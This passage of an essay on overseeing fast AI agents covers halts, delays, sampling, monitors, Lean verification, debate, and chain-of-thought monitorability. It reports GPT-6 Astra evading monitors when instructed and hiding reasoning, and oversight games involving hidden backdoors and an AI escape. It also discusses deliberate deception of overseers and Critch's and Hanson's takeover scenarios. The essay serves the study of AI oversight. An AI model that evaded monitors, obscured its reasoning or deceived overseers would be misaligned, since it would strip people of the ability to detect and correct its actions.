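Recommended measures include giving reviewers regular breaks, rotating them between tasks, and having them practise the work without AI. An employer can also plant known errors in an agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them. But these tests are a form of workplace surveillance, and managers could use the results to judge staff. Reviewers may also learn to look for planted errors and miss real ones. Some other measures make people stop and think before they approve anything, but early evidence suggests that users dislike systems designed this way.

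### Remedies and their costs

The table shows how six remedies affect the agent that takes 10 actions a second and the agent that takes 600 an hour. It assumes that 5% of actions are irreversible, that an automatic system reacts in a tenth of a second, and that a monitor flags 1% of actions.

| Remedy | 10 actions a second, five minutes to react | 600 actions an hour, 60 reviews an hour |
|---|---|---|
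| Approval only for irreversible actions | 2,850 reversible actions before a stop | 30 requests an hour, no queue |
| Automatic halt | 1 action before a stop | Backlog unchanged |
| Random sample of one action in ten | 3,000 actions before a stop | No queue, but 5,400 actions never read |
| Five-minute delay before actions take effect | None takes effect if people spot the problem in the queue | Backlog unchanged |
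| Hardware ten times slower | 300 actions before a stop | No backlog |
| Automated monitor | 1 action before a stop, if the monitor recognises the problem | 6 flagged actions an hour |

Asking for approval only when an action is irreversible saves human attention for the decisions that most need it. But someone has to decide in advance which actions are irreversible, and this can be difficult. An agent can restore a deleted file from a backup, but it can't make people forget a private document it has published. Many reversible actions can also add up to something irreversible. The agent also has to wait for each approval, and for a fast agent the wait can last days of subjective time.

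Automatic halts react much faster than people, but only to things a program can measure, such as a price or the number of deleted files. A stricter threshold catches more real trouble but causes more false alarms. Stopping can also do harm, as it did in the 2010 flash crash, when many trading firms withdrew from the market at once. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database might leave it worse off than if it had finished.

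Checking a random sample of actions works well for finding faults that recur. If a reviewer checks one action in ten, the chance of seeing a fault at least once is about 96% if it affects 30 actions, but only 10% if it affects one. A company can therefore use sampling to estimate how reliable an agent usually is, but sampling offers little protection against a single disastrous action, because the reviewer will probably miss it and can only find it after it has happened.

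A delay lets people cancel actions before they take effect. How much it slows an agent depends on whether each action needs the result of the one before. With a five-minute delay, an agent sending 3,000 unrelated emails can queue them all at once, and the last one goes out only five minutes later than it otherwise would. When each action does need the previous result, the same delay limits the agent to 12 actions an hour. A delay doesn't help if nobody checks the queue, or if the problem is invisible until the actions take effect.

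Slower hardware helps with both the late reaction and the backlog, because the system does less per minute. The system's depth is unchanged, but at a tenth of the speed the owner loses nine-tenths of the work. Running ten slow copies would recover that work but also bring back the backlog. Vinge made a related objection to building strict rules into a machine's mind. He thought effective rules would make the machine clearly less capable than unrestricted ones, so competition would favour the more dangerous machines. Anyone who deliberately ran a machine slowly would face the same pressure.

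Automated monitors are the only remedy that can check everything and respond at machine speed, which probably explains why the company in He and colleagues' study relied on them heavily. But people still have to review the alarms. At 10 actions a second, a monitor that flags 1% of actions produces 360 alarms an hour, six times as many as one reviewer can check.

Adding more monitors helps less if they make the same mistakes. Three monitors that each miss 10% of problems will all miss only one problem in 1,000 if their errors are independent, but one in ten if they all miss the same problems. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) found signs of this kind of overlap in reviews of scientific papers. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers. The AI reviewers were still useful, since 81.8%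 of the points that only they raised were correct.

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) surveyed people who received AI reviews in a trial at an AI conference that year. Of the respondents, 53.9% found the reviews useful, but 49.4% thought they had missed points that a human reviewer would probably have caught. The survey recorded opinions and did not count missed errors. The responses suggest that automated monitors are best used alongside human review, which requires keeping enough people who can still do it.

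Monitors can also read the reasoning a model writes before it acts, which may give earlier warning if that reasoning reliably predicts what the model will do. None of these remedies is enough alone. For an agent that can cause serious harm, the most promising combination is probably to halt it automatically when a measurable danger appears, require human approval for a short list of irreversible actions, and check the rest with monitors and random samples.

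### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise the Act, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's outputs, and resist the tendency to trust it too much. They must also be able to intervene, and to disregard, override or reverse its outputs. The article's provisions for intervening include a stop button or a similar way to halt the system safely. The EU has postponed the Act's duties until December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for others.

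These requirements cover both late reactions and backlogs, but the article sets no maximum reaction time and no minimum share of outputs that people must review, so a stop button still counts even if someone presses it only after 3,000 actions. Mitchell and colleagues object that rules of this kind barely address whether overseers can realistically do what is required of them at each decision. To show that oversight was effective, a developer would have to measure it, for instance by timing how long people take to stop a simulated failure.

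The calls in 2026 to pace AI development apply the same reasoning to institutions, which also have reaction times and backlogs. If a law takes two years to pass and companies release a new generation of models every four months, six generations appear in that time. In September, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the industry needed to pace itself, while Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. Evaluators inside companies would mainly help outsiders see more of what is happening, and a slower pace would give governments more time to respond. But if one company slows down alone, the others can continue, just as prices kept falling elsewhere when the futures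 exchange paused trading in 2010. Even a pause that everyone joined would help only if governments and evaluators used the time to catch up.

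## Overseeing reasoning that people cannot follow

Slowing a machine down gives its overseers more time, but the extra time doesn't help if they can't understand its reasoning. A club player who sees a chess program give up its queen can study the position for a week and still not know whether the move is brilliant or a mistake. Slowing the program to one move a year would make little difference. If Deutsch is right that people can understand any explanation, the player could eventually understand the move, but that single move might take years of study.

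An overseer who can't follow a machine's reasoning can either approve answers they don't understand, or block them and lose the benefit of the machine. To do better, they need evidence about the answer that doesn't depend on understanding the reasoning.

### Checking an answer without knowing how to find it

Multiplying two numbers is much easier than recovering them from their product. Someone looking for the factors of 8,616,460,799 by trying each prime in turn would need nearly 8,700 divisions before one worked. At a minute each, that is about 18 eight-hour days. If a machine answers 89,681 × 96,079, a person can check it with pencil and paper in a few minutes. Wrong factors would give a different product however clever the machine is, so the person doesn't have to trust it.

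This works because the answer includes the evidence needed to check it, which many answers don't. In the packing problem, a machine can show that some selection of objects has the right weight by listing them. If it answers that no selection does, there may be no short proof to check.

Machine-checked proofs, like those Astra wrote in Lean for the Erdős problems, extend the method to most of mathematics. An author who can't prove a step can write "sorry" in its place, and Lean reports the gap. Quartz (2026) noted that the Lean proofs of ten results OpenAI released in August contained no "sorry".

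Lean does not check whether a theorem, as written, is what its author meant. The twin prime conjecture, for example, is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly 2. Suppose someone writes it in Lean as "for every number $N$, there are primes $p$ and $q$ above $N$ that differ by at most 2", and forgets to require that $p$ and $q$ be different. Any prime above $N$, paired with itself, then qualifies. Euclid proved that there are infinitely many primes, so this version has a short proof, which Lean would accept even though the actual conjecture would still be unproved.

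Someone who knows the subject therefore has to read the formal statement and the definitions it uses. This is usually much less work than reading the proof, because a Lean proof can be very long, while most Erdős problems take only a few lines to state.

Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new, so a proof that has already been published can pass. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had found published solutions that Bloom didn't know about when he listed the problems as open.

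### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model and published the results it considered significant, grouped into 372 families. The average result used as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

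Many of OpenAI's AI-generated math manuscripts came with Lean proofs, but a company representative said about half the results were released without full verification, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. OpenAI warned that some results without Lean proofs could contain errors. It promised to publish corrections as new versions and keep the old ones public, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports.

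OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of one wrong sign, which invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction used in the other two. It also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. The proof checker Lean would reject a step that depended on a wrong sign, so the withdrawn arguments presumably had no complete Lean proof. But Lean does not check citations, or whether the theorem proved in Lean matches the one in the accompanying paper.

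Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but it includes only the errors OpenAI's own audit had found by then. Outside confirmation was limited in October. An independent panel of mathematicians that OpenAI had consulted said the release included solutions to "hundreds" of open questions, but did not endorse them. Mathematicians had not confirmed the most prominent claims, such as a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. Epoch AI's count of solved Erdős problems at the end of the month included results from the release, which suggests outsiders had accepted a small part of it.

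Some of the papers are also very hard to read. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. If that result has a sound Lean proof, mathematicians can still rely on the theorem, although they may learn little from it. Without one, they have almost no basis for trusting it. OpenAI wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), about an earlier set of research problems, that correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

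There is therefore a good case for holding back unreadable results until they have Lean proofs. Formalising a result can take much less time than finding it. Mint reports that OpenAI's model spent about 88 hours on its proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and that formalising and verifying it took another 17. Formalising may take relatively longer in fields whose basic definitions nobody has yet written in Lean.

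Formal proof is harder to use outside mathematics. An engineer can prove that a program meets a specification, but someone has to write the specification first. The rule "never send customer data to outsiders" is easy to state, but a proof would need exact definitions of "customer data" and "outsider."

### Debate before a human judge

When no program can check an answer, a second AI system may be able to find errors in it. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a human judge decides who wins. Developers would train both systems on the judge's verdicts, hoping that honest arguments would win more often.

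The idea comes from interactive proofs in complexity theory, in which a verifier with little computing power questions a much more powerful prover and can confirm claims it could not have worked out alone. Debate adds a second powerful party with an interest in exposing the first one's false claims.

Suppose Alice gives a total for a ledger with 1,048,576 entries, and Bob says she is wrong. Alice has to give separate totals for the two halves, and the judge checks that they add up to her figure. If her figure is wrong, at least one of the half totals must be wrong too. Bob picks a half with a wrong total, Alice splits it again, and after 20 rounds they reach a single entry, which the judge looks up. The judge has done 20 additions instead of about a million.

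Irving and colleagues proved more generally that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to polynomial work can correctly decide any problem that a computer could solve with polynomial memory, even if the computer would need exponential time. A judge who just reads one side's proof can decide only problems whose answers have short proofs, which complexity theorists believe is a much smaller class.

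For example, the debate might be over a large change to a company's software. The critic claims that one function returns a wrong value, and the author defends the function by citing a code library's documentation. The critic answers that the company runs a different version of the library, so the judge only has to look up the version number.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Bob wins the ledger debate because he can add up each half and see which one is wrong. In other problems, he may know that a claim is false but be unable to say where the argument for it fails.

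Quick tests can show that a number with hundreds of digits isn't prime without revealing its factors. Suppose Alice, in a debate with Bob, claims that such a number is prime. She divides the possible factors into 1,024 ranges and says that none contains a factor. Bob knows from a quick test that at least one of her claims is false, but to win he has to pick a false one, which may be as hard as factoring the number. If only one range contains a factor, a guess succeeds one time in 1,024. Alice may not know which claim is false either. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and such arguments arose naturally in early experiments with debate.

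*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different task for Bob. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, only states how probable each one is. Alice must then choose one of his probabilities and argue that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

In a simplified version of the example, Bob gives each range a 99.9% chance of containing no factor. Over 1,024 ranges, those small doubts add up to enough doubt to defeat Alice's false claim, even though nobody has found the flaw. She can't show that any particular estimate is badly wrong, because she doesn't know where the factor is.

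But an honest Alice would lose to the same doubts if she used this argument about a number that really was prime. The method therefore guarantees her a win only if she has a stable argument, one whose conclusion holds when the probabilities change slightly. For prime numbers, she could use one of the short proofs that mathematicians already know. Some true claims may have no stable argument that anyone can find, and the method rejects them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this loss for the sake of safety.

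They prove that an honest Bob wins on average against a dishonest Alice while using about as much computation as she does. An earlier preprint had an error in the main theorem, which three of them found and fixed. The proof assumes that people answer the small questions correctly, and it doesn't show that training would produce an honest Alice or a competent Bob.

### How oversight fares as the gap grows

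Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how well weaker AI models oversee stronger ones. They had models play four games between an overseer and an opponent, and fitted lines showing how skill in each role rises with general ability. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the opponent were 400 Elo points stronger. In an ordinary contest, a player that much weaker has an expected score of about 9%.

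| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the one hidden enemy in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a fault that someone deliberately hid in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

The estimates assume nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees a stronger one still. Smaller steps are easier, but every step has to succeed. Suppose the overseer's role in some game is easier than the opponent's by the equivalent of 400 points. One step of 400 points succeeds 50% of the time. A step of 200 points succeeds 76% of the time, so two such steps both succeed 58% of the time. With four steps of 100 points, all four succeed 52% of the time.

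Debate did best because more capable models were better judges but not better at misleading a judge. In Backdoor Code, greater ability helped the opponent more, mainly because stronger models more often managed to write a working hidden fault.

These numbers are a rough guide at best. The overseers were models, not people, and the measure of general ability came from a website where people vote on chatbots' answers. The debate figure comes from a favourable setting. On one of the other sets of questions, more capable judges did hardly any better, and Engels and colleagues assumed that the two debaters would oppose each other instead of colluding. They also found that success rates fall further as the systems under oversight get stronger. These results are a good reason not to rely on a long chain of AI overseers without testing each link.

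### Reading the chain of thought

The reasoning a model writes before its answer can also help an overseer who can't follow all of it. Someone who doesn't understand a model's mathematics would still understand a sentence about hiding a failed test. In *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), OpenAI reported that monitoring this reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

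A transformer can do only a limited number of serial steps in one pass, so it has had to write down at least part of any long argument. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and elsewhere, calls this a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. The opportunity is fragile partly because a different design could let a model reason at length without writing anything readable.

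Opaque serial depth measures how far a model can reason in this hidden way. It is the longest chain of operations between one readable point and the next. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated it for the Gemma 3 models. The result depends on which points count as readable. DiffusionGemma, for example, refines a draft over as many as 48 rounds. If people can read the drafts between rounds, its opaque serial depth is about 1.1 times that of the comparable ordinary model, according to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*. If they can't, it is roughly 48 times as large.

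Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a standard that developers can apply before they train a model. A model's written tokens count as readable if it first learned to produce them by imitating material that people can understand. Developers must not have added new outputs that lack such a meaning, or turned the tokens into a code for some other kind of data. For an ordinary transformer with $L$ layers, an internal width of $d$ and a text of $S$ tokens, the depth is roughly

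$$L \times (4\log_2 d + \log_2 S + 17)$$

A model with 100 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 8,600. Doubling the length of the text adds only 100 to the depth, while doubling the number of layers doubles it. No publicly available model that reasons in text exceeds about 17,000, and the figure has grown slowly.

Latent reasoning would change this. A model that reasons latently feeds its internal state back into itself instead of writing a token, so its opaque depth grows with every step. If the 100-layer model took 1,000 such steps, its depth would be 8.6 million. A looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times for each token, increases depth less, since running them twice only doubles it.

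A model with low opaque depth has to write out long reasoning, but the text may still be unintelligible or misleading. Sheffield and colleagues count written reasoning as readable even if training has garbled it, because nobody can predict from a model's design whether that will happen. They therefore recommend reporting opaque depth alongside direct tests of how well monitors work.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

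OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought, and the text was less likely to reveal misbehaviour. Astra sometimes evaded its monitors when OpenAI instructed it to.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra independently and also found it harder to monitor. The country's AI minister, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, said Astra could solve significantly harder problems without showing its reasoning, and that the reasoning it did write was more compressed and sometimes harder to interpret.

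OpenAI stressed that most of this evidence came from tests that told the model to avoid detection, and that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. Both claims may be true, but people find bad behaviour partly by reading a model's reasoning, so a low count of violations is weaker evidence of good behaviour if the reasoning reveals less. OpenAI later added a note to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish reliability.

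The cause of the decline is disputed. Press reports said that Astra used a looped transformer. OpenAI said it was confident that changes to the model's design had not caused the decline, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues reply that Astra could still be two or three times as deep as the models just before it, which may have been shallower than GPT-4. A factor of two can matter, since doubling the layers in He and colleagues' small models more than tripled the number of steps the models could track in one pass. OpenAI knows Astra's design but has published too little about it for outsiders to check.

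According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent it set for other companies, which might adopt looping and take it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard. Both men had signed the 2025 paper. A limit on opaque depth would be a sensible part of such a standard because companies could state it in advance, though outsiders would need access to a model's design to confirm it.

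### Whether long reasoning fails at random

An overseer who can't follow a model's reasoning can still run the model several times and compare the answers. This helps catch random errors but not systematic ones.

Suppose the right answer to a question is 100. One model always answers 110, and another answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half, so both are off by 10 every time. An overseer who averages many answers from the second model gets about 100, and can tell from the disagreement among the answers that something is wrong. If the overseer asks the first model again, it answers 110 again, and nothing reveals the error.

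Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this distinction to study how models fail. On average,

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

where bias is the systematic part and variance the random part. The first model's squared bias is 100 and its variance is 0, while the second model's figures are the reverse. They call variance's share of the total "error-incoherence". For most tests, they ran each question at least 30 times on models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini.

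The random share of errors rose with the length of the reasoning on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. Harder questions take more reasoning, so the study also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were more random. Larger models' errors were less random on easy questions but not on the hardest ones.

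Random errors can make up a larger share of the total error even as they shrink. If squared bias falls from 50 to 5 and variance from 50 to 20, the total error falls from 100 to 25 while the random share rises from 50% to 80%. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for the comparison within questions. A long chain of plausible reasoning may justify more of the possible answers than a short one, in which case the pattern comes from the questions and not the models.

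Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that a high share of random error reveals little about safety, and that the study largely assumes away models that deliberately deceive their overseers. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the study, replied that he expects measured trends to predict the behaviour of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do. The objection is strong for deliberate deception, because a model that behaves well whenever people test it would add nothing to the measured bias.

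An overseer should have important reasoning repeated where possible. Averaging the answers of $E$ separate runs cut the variance to about $1/E$ and left the bias unchanged. Averaging is much harder for an agent that acts on the world, because actions such as sending an email can't be averaged. To catch systematic errors, the overseer needs a check that doesn't share the model's bias, such as a proof checker, an experiment or a differently trained model.

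### Judgements that have no checker

A machine might advise a government to leave an alliance, and give reasons that no minister can fully follow. The ministers would see the outcome of only one choice, so they could not compare it with the alternative, and a good outcome might be luck. A proof could show that the advice follows from its premises, but people would dispute the premises. A debate could narrow the disagreement to one small question for a judge, but that question might be whether a trade-off is acceptable, and reasonable judges could answer it differently.

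Repeating the question helps less here too. Hägele and colleagues found that models' answers to open-ended safety questions varied more when the models reasoned for longer. They could not measure bias, because there was no correct answer to compare against. If a machine always recommended the same mistaken policy, its answers would look consistent and this measure would miss the mistake.

Overseers can still check parts of advice whose reasoning they cannot follow. A proposal to tax sugar contains arithmetic, claims about existing law, and perhaps a forecast of next year's sales. If these are wrong, overseers have good reason to reject the proposal. Even when they are right, the case for the tax may depend on how much weight to give people's health against their freedom to choose.

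Ethical questions are harder still, because no later event will show that a government was right to favour the young over the old. People can test a machine's principle on cases where they already have firm views, but if the principle conflicts with those views, they may not be able to tell which is wrong.

The stability condition from prover-estimator debate suggests a cautious rule for these cases of rejecting any plan whose justification would fail if a few uncertain estimates were slightly off. An overseer can often test this without following the whole argument, by changing the estimates and asking for the conclusion again. The rule would also reject some good plans, and the overseer could not tell which ones.

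## Working and living with faster minds

At a speed factor of 1,000, a person who takes ten seconds to reply keeps the other mind waiting for nearly three hours. The person notices nothing unusual. If the mind spends an hour of its own time on an answer, the answer arrives after 3.6 seconds. One short exchange might go like this:

| Step | Time for the person | Time for the fast mind |
|---|---|---|
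| The person asks a 40-word question aloud | 15 seconds | 4.2 hours |
| The mind works out an answer | 3.6 seconds | 1 hour |
| The person reads the answer, 200 words long | 40 seconds | 11 hours |
| The person considers what to say next | 10 seconds | 2.8 hours |
| Total | 69 seconds | 19 hours |

The mind thinks for about 5% of the exchange and could spend the rest on something else. At a factor of 26, closer to today's fast models, the ten-second pause lasts just over four minutes for the mind.

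*The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) cites older research in which people lost their train of thought after a delay of about one second and their attention drifted after about ten. A mind with human attention running at 1,000 times human speed would reach the ten-second point after a hundredth of a second. No person can reply that quickly, so both sides would do better with fewer, longer messages, like those people sent when letters went by ship. The person could send the background, the goal and any likely objections in one message. The mind could use the wait to prepare answers to the twenty most likely replies.

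Whether the wait is tedious depends on the kind of mind. An emulation of a human brain would probably need to slow down, pause or find other work. A system with no experience of waiting can't be bored by it. A typical chatbot does no computation on a conversation between messages, so waiting ten years for a reply involves no more subjective time for it than waiting ten seconds. For such a system, the three hours are only a measure of how much thinking it could have done.

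### Bargaining and delegation

A ten-minute deadline in a negotiation gives a mind running at 1,000 times human speed the equivalent of about a week to study the offer. A person negotiating with it can reduce this advantage by asking for the terms in writing and taking several days to consider them, or by using a fast agent of their own.

Slow bargaining may even favour the person. In a well-known model by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, two sides take turns to propose how to divide a gain, and both lose by delay. If the offers follow one another quickly, the first side's share is

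$$\frac{r_2}{r_1 + r_2}$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rates at which the two sides discount the future. Suppose both are equally impatient per subjective year. By the calendar, the fast mind is then 1,000 times as impatient as the person, and it gets only one part in 1,001. But the model assumes that both sides already reason perfectly, so it gives the fast mind no credit for its extra thinking time. The person's advantage also disappears if the machine can pause itself or doesn't mind waiting.

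When people delegate work to a fast machine, waiting for their replies can cancel most of its speed advantage. Suppose an agent with a speed factor of 1,000 has a question after every hour of its work, and its owner takes a minute to answer. The agent works for 3.6 seconds, then waits for 60, so its effective speed factor is only about 57. If it has a question only after every 40 hours of its work, the effective factor rises to about 700.

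This favours handing over large tasks, with instructions on what to do when in doubt. But the agent can then do more work before anyone notices a misunderstanding. An owner who takes an hour for lunch may come back to 1,000 hours of work, about half a year at full time, all based on one misread sentence. The agent can redo it in another hour if the work stayed on the machine. If the agent acted on the outside world, the owner faces the problems of overseeing fast agents.

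### Whether people trust a quick answer

People can't see the hours of thought behind a machine's answer that arrives in seconds, and they often judge work by the effort it seems to have taken. In an experiment by Kruger and colleagues, participants rated a painting more highly if they believed the artist had spent 18 hours on it instead of four.

Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020), in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, tested whether people judge machines in the same way, using seven studies with 1,928 participants in total. In one, participants imagined that they were sales officers receiving forecasts from a colleague or an algorithm. The forecasts supposedly came either quickly (e.g. "immediately") or slowly (e.g. "after a long pause"). Participants rated the colleague's slow forecasts as more accurate than the quick ones, but the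 algorithm's slow forecasts as less accurate. Both effects were small, at about 0.15 standard deviations.

Participants took slowness as a sign of effort in both people and algorithms. Effort improved their opinion of a person's forecast, because they thought forecasting was hard for people, but not of an algorithm's, because they thought it was easy for algorithms. In another study, with money at stake, participants relied more on an algorithm's quick sports predictions than on its slow ones.

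If this explanation is right, a pause should do less harm, and may even help, when people think the task is hard for a machine. Park, Barber and colleagues (2019) found an effect in that direction in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users’ Assessments of the Algorithm’s Accuracy*. They were interested in algorithms that help with serious decisions, such as parole.

Tan and colleagues had 240 participants use a chatbot to write or to get advice. All of them used the same model, but the software delayed its answers so that they began after 2, 9 or 20 seconds, depending on the group. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the answers' thoughtfulness at 5.76 after two seconds, 6.09 after nine and 6.11 after twenty. They also found the answers more useful after nine seconds than after two. Trust did not differ significantly between the groups. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, about 31% took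 it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing.

People seem less patient in spoken conversation. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) compared talking characters that replied after delays of 1.5 to 6.5 seconds. Longer delays made the characters seem less competent and less engaging, and 31 of 54 participants preferred the quickest.

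Showing a machine's thinking can also change how people judge it. Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026), in *Watching AI Think*, had 234 people ask a chatbot for help with a habit and with a difficult feeling. Some first saw a five-second panel in which the chatbot described its aim of giving expert guidance. They rated it 72 out of 100 for understanding and trust, compared with 62 from people who saw no panel. Some of the difference may come from the five-second wait, which the second group did not have. Three of the four questions behind the score were about understanding, and one was about trust.

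The displayed "thinking" was a separate text that a model had written about the chatbot's values. The chatbot produced its actual advice from the same instructions for everyone. So both experiments improved people's opinion of a chatbot without making it think any harder. Neuroscience News' *Faster AI Isn't Always Perceived as Better* raises the worry that people may trust slow systems too much. At a speed factor of 1,000, a machine can do half an hour of thinking in two seconds, but it may also take twenty seconds to answer without thinking at all, so the delay is a poor guide to how carefully it has considered something.

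### People as plants

The AI researcher Andrew Critch uses the speed gap to explain why AI might endanger humanity. He found that people kept asking him for a single story of how things could go wrong, then thought of a way to prevent it and stopped worrying. So he began by showing some of them a slow-motion video of people standing on a station platform.

He then asks them to imagine AI systems all over the world thinking and acting 10 million times faster than people for a year. The systems would have 10 million years of their own time, and each human second would last them almost four months. To them, people would seem like plants or rocks, barely moving and easy to take apart for fuel or carbon. He adds that human civilisation shows little regard for plants or insects. He has tried the comparison on about 30 people, half of them with the video. He thought that those who watched it spent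 longer thinking up their own ideas of what could go wrong, but the test was informal and Critch was the only judge.

The factor of 10 million comes from comparing the speeds of chips and neurons, which greatly overstates how fast machines think. Some readers replied that the argument mostly holds at a factor of 100, where a year would feel like a century to the machine and each spoken word would seem to take about 37 seconds. Another reader calculated from the frame rates that the video slows people down by a factor of only about 26. By the condensed-thought measure, Gemini 3.5 Flash already thinks about 26 times faster than people.

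A more serious objection is that physical action stays slow. Moving an object 100 times faster takes 10,000 times the energy, and giving a drone a faster-thinking controller doesn't make it fly faster. A machine that wanted to take people apart would first have to build the equipment, and if it needed human help, it would have to wait for humans. Critch's defenders answer that a fast mind could hold thousands of conversations at once, earn money from many jobs and hire people for the physical work. Organisations that let machines act without waiting for people would also have an advantage over those that didn't. Physical delays would give people more time to respond than Critch's picture suggests, but wouldn't necessarily make them safe.

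The comparison with plants is weakest as an account of motives. People swat flies, which react faster than they do, and protect ancient trees that hardly change in a human lifetime. Unlike plants, people can also talk, make agreements and explain what they want. One reader doubted that a superintelligence would care only about people's atoms, since people are the only beings known to have created one and there are easier sources of carbon. Speed alone doesn't give a machine harmful aims, but Critch's comparison illustrates well how little time people might have if a fast machine had them.

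### A society with many speeds

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) examines an economy in which minds run at many different speeds. He assumes that emulations, or "ems", are the first cheap machines with human-level intelligence, and that owners can copy them and run them at almost any speed they will pay for. He expects a typical em to run at 1,000 times human speed. In his scenario the economy doubles every few weeks, but three weeks feel like 57 years to a typical em. Much slower ems would see their jobs change during their careers.

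Ems who often talk to one another would want similar speeds, since otherwise the faster one would always be waiting. Hanson therefore expects speeds to cluster around a few standards, each about eight times the one below, perhaps 125, 1,000 and 8,000 times human speed. Cities may have separate districts for different speeds, and visiting another speed's culture would be an exotic holiday. Ems from different clusters could still talk normally if the slower one moved temporarily to faster hardware.

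This arrangement would suit fast managers. A manager who runs at the same speed as the staff can hold eight one-hour meetings in the staff's eight-hour day. One who runs eight times faster can hold 64, if each employee speeds up for the meeting. A fast em can also do two closely connected jobs, so that two slower ems don't have to coordinate. In an important negotiation, it has more time to think about each offer.

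Hanson concludes that faster ems would tend to be richer, win more arguments and hold key positions, all of which people associate with high status. The gaps between speed clusters would then divide society into classes. He also expects subordinates to show their feelings openly while bosses hide theirs. Talking fast would impress nobody because any em can pay for speed, so ems would show off by being clever instead.

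Ems would eventually have to retire because brains become less flexible with experience. MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016) puts their useful career at about a subjective century. Running slowly costs much less per day, so a retired em could live cheaply at human speed, but more would happen in the world during each year of its life. Hanson guesses that the whole em era might last only a year or two. A typical em could live 1,000 to 2,000 years in that time, but the retiree would live only one or two years before something unpredictable followed.

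Ordinary humans would be in much the same position as these retirees. They could no longer earn wages, but as a group they would own assets that quickly grew in value. Hanson thinks ems might feel gratitude towards them, though not respect, and might leave their property alone, as people today rarely rob pensioners. The speed gap makes this comparison less reassuring, because for humans to keep their property for ten months, typical ems would have to respect their claims for what felt to the ems like more than 800 years. People who owned nothing when their wages disappeared would need help.

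Several of these conclusions depend on the assumption that the machines are copies of human brains:

| Conclusion | Does it depend on copied brains? |
|---|---|
| Similar speeds cluster | Partly. Any minds that constantly exchange messages lose time when their speeds differ, but some software can wait at no cost to itself. |
| Fast minds become bosses | Partly. Coordination may be easier in one fast mind, but other software might not need managers. |
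| Speed brings status | Mostly. It assumes human feelings about rank. |
| Old workers slow down | Yes. Developers can replace an outdated model or retrain it. |
| Humans can't earn wages | Partly. Machines unlike people may leave some jobs that people do better. |

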